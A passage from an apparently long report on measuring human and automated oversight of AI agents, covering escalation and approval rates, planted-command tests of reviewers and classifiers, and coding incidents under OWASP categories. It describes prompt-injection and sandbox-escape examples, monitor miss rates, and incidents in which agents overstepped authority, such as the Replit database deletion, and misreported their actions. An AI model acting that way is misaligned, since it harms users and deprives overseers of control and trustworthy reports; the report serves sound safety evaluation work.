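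On Anthropic's public API, where businesses build their own agents, human involvement instead fell as tasks became more complex. Claude, which again classified the tool calls, found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so the long tasks with the most room for error may also get the least step-by-step review.

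To find out why work stopped, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
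| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine agent stops was a request for approval before an action, the kind a safety metric is mainly meant to capture. Many interruptions had little to do with safety either. A deployer can therefore record a reason for each stop and report the safety-related ones separately.

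Baumann and colleagues independently collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked questions, the reverse of what Anthropic found. They interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The developers in this sample are early adopters, the data are more recent than Anthropic's, and the two teams may have classified questions differently, so it would be unwise to assume that either result holds for agents in general.

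The stop rate in the same logs depends heavily on what counts as a stop. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They also objected to about 46% of its responses, by correcting them, rejecting them or reporting a failure, and including these objections raises the rate to 50.2%. An objection to finished work is not an escalation, since the agent has already stopped, but it is worth logging because it may be the only record that something went wrong.

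### What approval prompts can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic infers that many people approve individual commands by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

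An approval rate cannot show whether reviewers are paying attention. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97% of them, and so might someone who clicked without reading. The lower approval rate for plans may suggest that people review commands less carefully, but people also reject plans because they would build the thing differently. Testing attention directly requires planting dangerous commands among the prompts, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

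The 97% also excludes every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python that can run almost any code, so in effect they allowed almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python".

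Such rules reduce the number of prompts without making the agent any safer, and the share of users with one was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Changes by the developer can have a larger effect. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. A deployer's escalation rate could therefore fall sharply between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 because a supplier changed a setting.

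### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August post also compares the harm that occurred under manual approval and in auto mode. The company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level.

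Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure and checks each action by hand, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to such systems. If many users switch to manual approval for dangerous work, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review just as well as the classifier.

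A second problem is that the percentages refer only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say in the post what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged, for example, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unintended harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode the worse of the two. This reversal requires a flagging rate in auto mode at least 2.6 times as high as in manual mode. That may be unlikely, but auto mode sessions can run for hours, which gives the safety systems more to flag.

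To isolate the effect of auto mode, Anthropic would have to assign it to users at random and grade a random sample of all their sessions, preferably with graders who did not know which mode each user had. The current comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode has not led to a surge in serious harm, but much weaker evidence that it cuts such harm by more than half.

### Handovers from customer-service agents

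In customer service, the usual equivalent of an escalation rate is the handover rate, the share of conversations that the agent passes to a person. Salesforce, a business software company, at first celebrated a rate of 1% on its help site. When staff read the conversations, they found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. The company made handovers easier and the rate rose to about 5%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, preferred the higher rate. His colleague Joe Inzerillo said customer satisfaction also rose.

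Companies publish resolution rates more often than handover rates, but a resolution rate depends heavily on how "resolved" is defined. Salesforce counts a conversation as resolved if it ends without a handover, and separately counts cases in which the customer confirms that the problem is solved. The broader definition counts a conversation as resolved even if the customer closes the window without getting a useful answer, or if the customer's request leads the agent to pay a stranger, as happened at the refund shop.

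VentureBeat gave Salesforce's resolution rate as 84% in mid-2025. On a more recent page, Salesforce says its agent has handled over five million conversations and resolved more than 63% of them "instantly". The agent may have got worse, the questions may have got harder, or "instantly" may exclude conversations that the earlier figure included. Intercom reports that its customer-service agent, Fin, has an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams. Intercom has tied its revenue to resolutions, so it has an incentive to define them generously.

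Salesforce has since started separately counting customers who ask for a person straight away, before the agent has tried to help. Other deployers could do the same. Otherwise, a handover rate partly measures how many customers dislike talking to software.

### Why a falling escalation rate is ambiguous

A falling escalation rate is good news if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions more reassuring, although Claude judged the successes and the staff may also have become better at giving instructions.

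The escalation rate can also fall because tasks become easier or just different. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code dropped from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Suppose 10% of these sessions involve an escalation, compared with 4% of all others. The overall rate would fall from 6.0% to 5.1% with no change in the agent or the checks. An analyst can remove this effect by calculating the rate for each type of task and weighting the rates by the old mix of tasks. In this example, the adjusted rate stays at 6.0%.

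A fall in escalations is dangerous when weaker checks cause it. If the refund shop raised its approval limit from €200 to €500, held payments on a morning like that Tuesday might fall from 12 to three. Total escalations would drop from 15 to six, or from 5% of tasks to 2%, and the agent could send larger sums to the wrong people. Escalations also fall, with similar risks, when users write broad permission rules, reviewers get tired, or an agent is too reluctant to hand tasks over to a person, as Salesforce's was.

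The escalation rate can fall because the agent has improved or because the checks have weakened, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A deployer can record the date of every change to a rule, a threshold or the model, and look for falls that coincide with one. It can also have someone inspect a random sample of the actions that nobody stopped. If harmful actions become more common in that sample while escalations fall, the checks are probably missing more. If they become rarer and neither the checks nor the tasks have changed, the agent has probably improved.

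This kind of analysis needs a complete record of actions, including the uneventful ones. Only 20% of the developers studied in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. The study recommends that teams review an agent's actions separately from its code, since clean final code does not show which files the agent deleted, or where it sent data, along the way.

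## What experiments show about human and automated review

Logs don't mark the dangerous actions that got through review, so logs alone can't show what share review stopped. To measure this, a tester can plant simulated dangerous actions, which do no harm, among the real ones and record whether review stops them. With enough planted items, and some harmless actions for comparison, the tester can calculate review recall (the share of dangerous actions stopped), review precision (the share of stops that were justified) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions stopped).

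Reviewers can stop only the actions that reach them, so the recall of the whole process is the share of dangerous actions that reach a reviewer multiplied by the reviewer's own recall. The refund shop's clerk refused the only wrong payment that the €200 rule held, but the process caught only one of 47 wrong payments. Testing the clerk alone with planted wrong payments would have made the process look safer than it was.

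*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, because heavy workloads, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. Until recently there was little evidence on how much these problems weaken human review of agents' work.

### Anthropic's experiment with paid testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Auto mode judged the same commands.

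The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a recall of 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both blocked 137 commands, and both allowed the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
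| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers, with either able to stop a command, would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that people and software fail independently, predicts that about 100 commands would get past both, but 110 did.

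People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The drop could also be partly a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Randomizing the planted prompt's position and making sure every tester reached it would separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did this.

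The experiment has other limits. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and people guarding a live database may read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is a group average. It could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt or that everyone reads one prompt in seven. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only ten, a single command could account for most of auto mode's 116 misses, and the 89% would be much less certain than 1,053 trials suggest.

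Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in a post announcing that the product would become the default. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, though the gap on real projects could be much smaller. The comparison is also with people clicking through approvals as they ordinarily do. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it warned that the classifier could be worse for someone who carefully checks every action.

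### Recall depends on what the tester plants

The same automated check has different miss rates on different material. In an earlier test, in March 2026, Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, each one changes the result by about two percentage points. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, it missed 5.7%. In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on requests they had deliberately made ambiguous, a much harder workload than ordinary use.

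Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the check. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Including unseen attacks makes this result more convincing, because a developer can easily tune a check to pass a known test.

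Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure is a sensible measure of how often Auto-review gets in users' way, but a poor measure of false alarms. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, Auto-review may have been right to reject some of the remaining 0.9%.

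### Why most stops can be false alarms

High recall doesn't guarantee high precision when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A check with 89% recall catches about nine. If it also stops 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, it raises about 40 false alarms. Of its 49 stops, nine are justified, so precision is about 18%. The general formula, where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, is:

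precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 89 | 40 | 69% |

The 0.4% comes from the March 2026 test and the 89% from the August experiment. Anthropic changed the classifier in between, so combining the two figures gives only a rough guide. It still shows why precision in one deployment is a poor predictor of precision in another, because the same check will have lower precision on an agent that makes fewer dangerous attempts.

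A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Auto mode has a fast first filter that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the filter flags. In the March test, the filter alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. If ten in 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would raise about 850 false alarms and have a precision of 1%. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

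Whether 40 false alarms matter depends on who handles them. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, Claude usually finds another route and the user loses little. If all 49 stops went to a person, more than four in five would waste that person's time, and the next dangerous command would arrive after a long run of harmless ones.

### Other experiments with human reviewers

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 participants who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of those seven, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The prompts described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes,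 and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The actions also differed in seriousness. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

The same participants refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. About 87% of their refusals were correct, largely because unwanted actions were so common. If only one action in a thousand had been unwanted and their refusal rates for each kind of action had stayed the same, about one refusal in a hundred would have been correct.

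For a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven unwanted actions, so the model's recall was 100%, which is the figure a deployer would have reported by counting each referral as a catch. Participants then approved 46% of the seven, which reduced the recall of the whole process to 54%.

Yan let a third group write standing rules, such as never letting the assistant spend money. This group stopped about 40% of unwanted actions, the fewest of any group. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved the action.

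Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. The supplied checks caught some of these defects but missed the silent ones. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, although skill in Python did.

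A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Practice may explain some of that, but the increase is encouraging for anyone planning to give reviewers feedback.

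Better displays of an agent's work may not make human reviewers much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, in each of which 12 people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. The final display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

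Supervisors can also prevent harm without understanding the danger. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight tasks themselves on websites designed to manipulate them, and watched recordings of an agent doing eight more. When supervising, they avoided ten of the 16 kinds of trick more often, four equally often and two less often. But they noticed fewer of the tricks, because they watched the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. They often avoided harm by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Every site contained a trick, so the experiment could not measure how many harmless tasks such cautious supervisors would also have ended.

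### Approval fatigue in everyday work

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which actions were dangerous, so evidence of fatigue is less direct. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in those projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient across the board. The agents may have improved, though, and better code needs fewer comments. The researchers lean towards habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

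Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry. Uninformative prompts also make review less effective, even when the reviewer is alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

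Planted tests are occasional, so a deployer also needs warning signs to watch between them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less often. Review time should be measured only while the reviewer has the item open. In the data that Yu and colleagues analysed, the median time from submission to review more than tripled even as comments declined, probably because the code spent longer waiting in a queue.

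### How to run planted tests safely

Airports have long tested baggage screeners during real work. Software inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted, and if so the screener inspects the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a planted image. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did when auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted test items can measure reviewers' detection skill, at least in baggage screening.

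Scoring individual screeners reliably takes many test images. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images by their formula, in which a test k times as long raises reliability from r to kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

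Suppose the refund shop's clerk reviews 30 held payments a day and the shop adds one planted payment, about 3% of the total. It would take 100 working days, or nearly five months, to reach 100 tests. A quarterly report could therefore give the recall of a whole team but should not rank its members. The shop could run the tests as follows:

1. Plant only text. The request names an invented customer and has no connection to the payment tool, so approving it pays nobody. If it takes the place of a real request, the real one waits and appears afterwards.
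2. Tell the clerks that tests take place, but not when. One manager on duty should know which requests are planted, in case an alarmed clerk starts to shut the agent down.
3. Vary the items. They should cover the kinds of mistake that would cost the most and include some that are hard to spot. Harmless requests that look odd will show how often clerks refuse good ones.
4. Test the whole process as well, by sending invented requests of all sizes through a copy of the system. This would have exposed the problem with payments below €200.
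5. Give feedback as soon as the clerk decides.
6. Label planted items in the log and leave them out of escalation rates and incident counts.
7. Run any automated check on the same items in the copy, and keep some of them from the people who tune it.

Planting errors also changes the recall it is meant to measure, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Airports use planted images partly to make threats less rare. A clerk who sees a planted error every day may therefore catch more real errors than one who never sees any, and recall could drop if the shop stopped testing.

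*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, record when and why they override an AI decision, and report test results to senior management. If the clerks' recall fell during the day, their managers could shorten shifts or rotate staff between tasks. They could also send the clerks fewer harmless payments, provided that recall across the whole process, measured with the planted tests, did not fall.

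## How to assign an incident to OWASP categories

When a dangerous action gets past review and does harm, staff have to record what kind of failure it was. They can use the categories in OWASP's two lists, but OWASP wrote those to help developers and security teams set priorities, not to sort incidents. The categories overlap, so one incident often fits several. Without written rules, two careful people can categorize the same incident differently, and a change in who assigns the categories can be mistaken for a change in how the agents behave.

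### The two lists and when each applies

The LLM list is for a model that serves as one component of an application. The agent list is for a model that acts using tools, may carry memory from one session to the next, and can trigger events in other systems. The 2026 edition of the LLM list was the first to include this boundary, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the changes by the security software company Invicti. An agent contains a model, so most agent incidents need a code from each list. An incident involving a chatbot that only answers questions normally needs only an LLM code.

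The definitions below summarize the accounts by Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine. For entries that changed little, they also draw on *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents.

| 2026 code | Name | Plain definition | 2025 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | Text, images, audio or video in the input make the model follow instructions its operator did not give. | LLM01:2025 |
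| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals confidential, personal or proprietary data through a channel that should not carry it. | LLM02:2025 |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | A wrong or manipulated output can do damage because the application has too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act. | LLM06:2025 |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset, package or platform from outside is faulty or compromised. | LLM03:2025 |
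| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes a model, which can plant biases or back doors. | LLM04:2025 |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | Requests use up computing power or money without effective limits. | LLM10:2025 |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | A false or incomplete but credible output leads a person, a workflow or an agent to the wrong decision. | LLM09:2025 |
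| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions, tool descriptions or other material that the model sees and users should not. | LLM07:2025, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attackers exploit the numerical index that an application uses to look up documents for the model. | LLM08:2025 |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it. | LLM05:2025 |

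Misinformation and excessive agency are easy to confuse when an agent acts on its own mistake. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a software flaw and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. LLM07:2026 (misinformation) fits best because the false claim caused the damage. LLM03:2026 (excessive agency) is a better fit for the refund agent, which invented nothing but was free to do too much, since its new instructions let it pay on too weak a match.

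The categories on the agent list overlap even more, because an agent that an attacker has hijacked will usually also misuse a tool. Kumar and colleagues therefore set a minimum standard of evidence for each code in their incident registry. The table uses these standards as definitions. Most of the examples are from Sotiropoulos, and some are hypothetical.

| Code | Name | The evidence must show that | Example |
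|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | an attacker's content changed the agent's aim, decisions or course of action | Hidden text in an email turns a request for a summary into an order to send the whole thread outside. |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely, within the privileges it had | An agent with orders to clean up old items deletes valid records. |
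| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | someone abused credentials, an identity, or delegated or inherited privileges | A minor agent receives a powerful access token by mistake, and an attacker uses it to expose private code. |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | a plugin, tool server, package, model, dataset or update was hostile or compromised | An agent loads a third-party tool that contains malicious code. |
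| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | code or a command ran where it should not have been able to, or escaped a sandbox | An agent reads a web page, runs the script it offers and breaks out of its container. |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | corrupted stored or retrievable material affected later reasoning or tool use | Planted text enters an assistant's long-term memory and distorts its answers weeks later. |
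| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | someone forged, altered, intercepted or replayed a message on its way between agents | A fake agent joins a group and receives privileged instructions. |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | a fault spread beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows | One false alert leads a chain of security agents to shut down a healthy network. |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | a person relied too much on wrong or deceptive output and took the consequential action | A finance clerk approves a fraudulent payment that an agent has called verified. |
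| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | the agent acted harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authorised scope | An agent deletes a live database during a freeze on changes. |

Poisoned material belongs under ASI06 if it was in a data store and under ASI07 if someone tampered with it in transit. ASI08 requires a fault that spreads. It does not apply to the refund agent's 46 wrong payments, because they all resulted from the same faulty instruction and none caused the next.

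### Why the edition year belongs in the code

In the 2026 edition of the LLM list, only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept their numbers, and the other eight codes now refer to different categories. Suppose that every quarter a deployer has six incidents of excessive agency, two supply-chain incidents and one of unbounded consumption. If its log records only codes such as "LLM03" and "LLM06", then when it adopts the new edition, its LLM03 count will rise from two to six and its LLM06 count will fall from six to one, even though the incidents are the same.

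Old numbers will stay in use for some time. OWASP still has a page titled *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. The charts in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, use the 2025 edition, while OWASP's roundup of exploits from July to September 2026 uses the 2026 edition. A deployer that copies codes from both sources without the year will mix two numbering systems in one column.

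Translating old codes by name fixes most of the break in the trend line, but some definitions also changed. System Prompt Leakage covered only a model's standing instructions. Its successor, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the model's input that users cannot see. A leaked tool description from 2025 may therefore be recorded under another code or none. Data and Model Poisoning now also includes tampering with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. For categories like these, a deployer can recode the last few quarters' incidents under the new definitions and start the trend line at the earliest recoded quarter.

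The agent list has had only one edition, but its category names have varied. Sotiropoulos's slides, some of which reproduce a release candidate, call ASI06 both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning". A log should store the list's date next to the ASI code too, since a second edition could renumber the categories.

### A coding procedure

1. Establish the facts. Start from the most direct evidence, which for a deployer's own incidents means the action log and the state of the affected systems. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 public incident records against the most detailed source available and had to correct 76, usually over a number, a date or the name of a model. Sources contradicted another two. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's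 investigation put it down to human error. The agent's own account is not enough either, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

2. Decide who acted. Kumar and colleagues distinguish four situations: the agent acted, the AI system was the target, a person acted on its output, or researchers merely got a response out of it. They count an automatic step, such as fetching a file from an outside address, as the agent's action if no person chose it. If the system has no tools and a person did the harmful thing, the LLM list is usually enough.

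3. Test every ASI code against its minimum evidence. Going through all ten takes a few minutes and stops the coder from settling on the first name that sounds right. Missing information counts as unknown. If the log does not show whether a guardrail was running, the coder should not record that there was none.

4. Choose one primary code. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues take the one closest to the agent's decision, and the same rule works for OWASP codes. If hidden text in an email led an agent to forward files, ASI01 explains the decision better than ASI02, which describes only how the agent carried it out.

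5. Add a secondary code for each other mechanism that meets its standard of evidence, then choose LLM codes in the same way. The 2026 LLM edition has an appendix that maps its entries to the agent list. It can suggest candidates, but it links types of risk, so it cannot settle an individual case.

An incident can have secondary codes as well as a primary one, so a chart of all codes would count many incidents more than once. Kumar and colleagues gave 964 codes to the 451 records within the scope of the agent list, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of the records have more than one. For shares that add up to 100%, a deployer should count only primary codes. It can separately report how often each mechanism appeared as either a primary or a secondary code.

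OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (July 2025) covers incident response more broadly. A panel of experts wrote it for security staff in general, assuming no deep knowledge of generative AI. It came out before the agent list and a year before the current LLM list, so staff who follow it still have to take their codes from the newer documents.

The code should not carry information that belongs in other fields. The same mechanism can occur with or without an attacker, and in a laboratory as well as in live use. The refund agent's morning would produce this record:

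| Field | Possible entries | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Primary ASI code | One code, or "out of scope" | ASI02 |
| Secondary ASI codes | Any number | None |
| LLM codes, with year | One primary, any number of secondary | LLM03:2026 |
| Who acted | Agent; person acting on output; AI was the target; test response only | Agent |
| Attacker | Yes; no; researchers only; unknown | No |
| Harm | Real (an incident); near miss; demonstrated vulnerability | Real |
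| Severity | Level 1 to 4, for real harm only | 2 |
| Confidence in the facts | High; medium; low | High |
| Confidence in the code | High; medium; low, with the rival code | High |

A coder can be sure what happened but unsure which category it belongs to, so confidence in each needs its own field. Kumar and colleagues also separate the two. They mark a record as medium-confidence when it rests on second-hand reports, and use a separate flag when it is debatable who acted.

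### Severity needs its own scale

The number in an OWASP code shows the category's rank and doesn't measure an incident's damage. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incident records, so it mainly reflects how much practitioners worry about each type of risk. A single category can also cover the whole range of severity. For example, Hidden Context Exposure includes leaks that are merely informative and leaks that help an attacker run code on the system.

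A short scale is enough for most deployers, for example:

- Level 1: staff lost time, but nobody outside the organisation noticed.
- Level 2: outsiders lost money, data or service to an extent that the organisation can readily make good.
- Level 3: outsiders lost critical data or an important service, or the loss exceeded the limit the board has set.
- Level 4: someone died or suffered serious injury, or critical infrastructure suffered irreversible damage.

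The refund agent incident is level 2 because the right customers had their money by Friday. A near miss gets no level on this scale. A deployer can use a separate field to record how bad it could plausibly have been, so that nobody adds potential harm to actual harm.

OWASP also has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates how dangerous a known flaw is in a particular agent, whether or not anyone has exploited it. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Lakera, which sells AI security products, argues in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* that CVSS was not designed for agents and that a flaw with a moderate score can become far more serious once an agent acts on it. For example, a flaw in a document reader could have the same CVSS score in an assistant that only summarises files and in an agent that makes payments,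 but it is plainly more dangerous in the agent that makes payments.

The calculation in version 0.8 of the system, from OWASP, has four parts:

- the flaw's base score under CVSS version 4.0;
- an Agentic AI Risk Score, which rates ten features of the agent that can amplify the damage, such as its autonomy and memory;
- a threat multiplier;
- a mitigation factor.

The score falls into one of several severity bands. The security firm Spektion says the score is meant to reflect what the agent can do and reach in its actual environment.

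AIVSS is better suited to scoring flaws that await repair than to scoring incidents, because it starts from the score of a published software flaw. The refund agent's incident involved no such flaw, only a badly judged instruction. OWASP's document also includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. Numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so a flaw that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A board would learn more from the number of open flaws in each band than from an average score.

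A "risk 4" in an AIVSS assessment might have nothing to do with ASI04, because an earlier OWASP draft of AIVSS has ten "core risks" with their own names and order. One of them, the untraceability of agents, has no direct counterpart among the ASI codes. Spektion still described AIVSS as early-stage in mid-2026, so a deployer that uses it should store the version number with each score.

### Four cases and the doubtful choices in each

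| | Replit | EchoLeak | Amazon Q extension | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary ASI code | ASI10 | ASI01 | ASI04 | Out of scope |
| Secondary ASI codes | ASI02 | ASI02 | None | None |
| LLM codes | LLM03:2026 | LLM01:2026, then LLM02:2026 | LLM04:2026 | LLM07:2026 |
| Who acted | Agent | Agent | AI was the target | Person acting on output |
| Attacker | No | Researchers only | Yes | No |
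| Harm | Real | Demonstrated vulnerability | Near miss | Real |
| Severity | 3 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2 |
| Confidence in the code | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

#### Replit's deleted database

Even the basic facts of the July 2025 deletion need checking. Sotiropoulos's slides describe the deleted database as Replit's own, while Wang and colleagues say it belonged to SaaStr, a community for software founders that was using Replit's platform. Both accounts say the agent misreported what it had done.

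The evidence rule supports ASI10, the category Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose. The user had forbidden any change without permission, so the deletion was outside the agent's authorised scope, whatever the reason for it. The evidence rule also covers deceptive behaviour.

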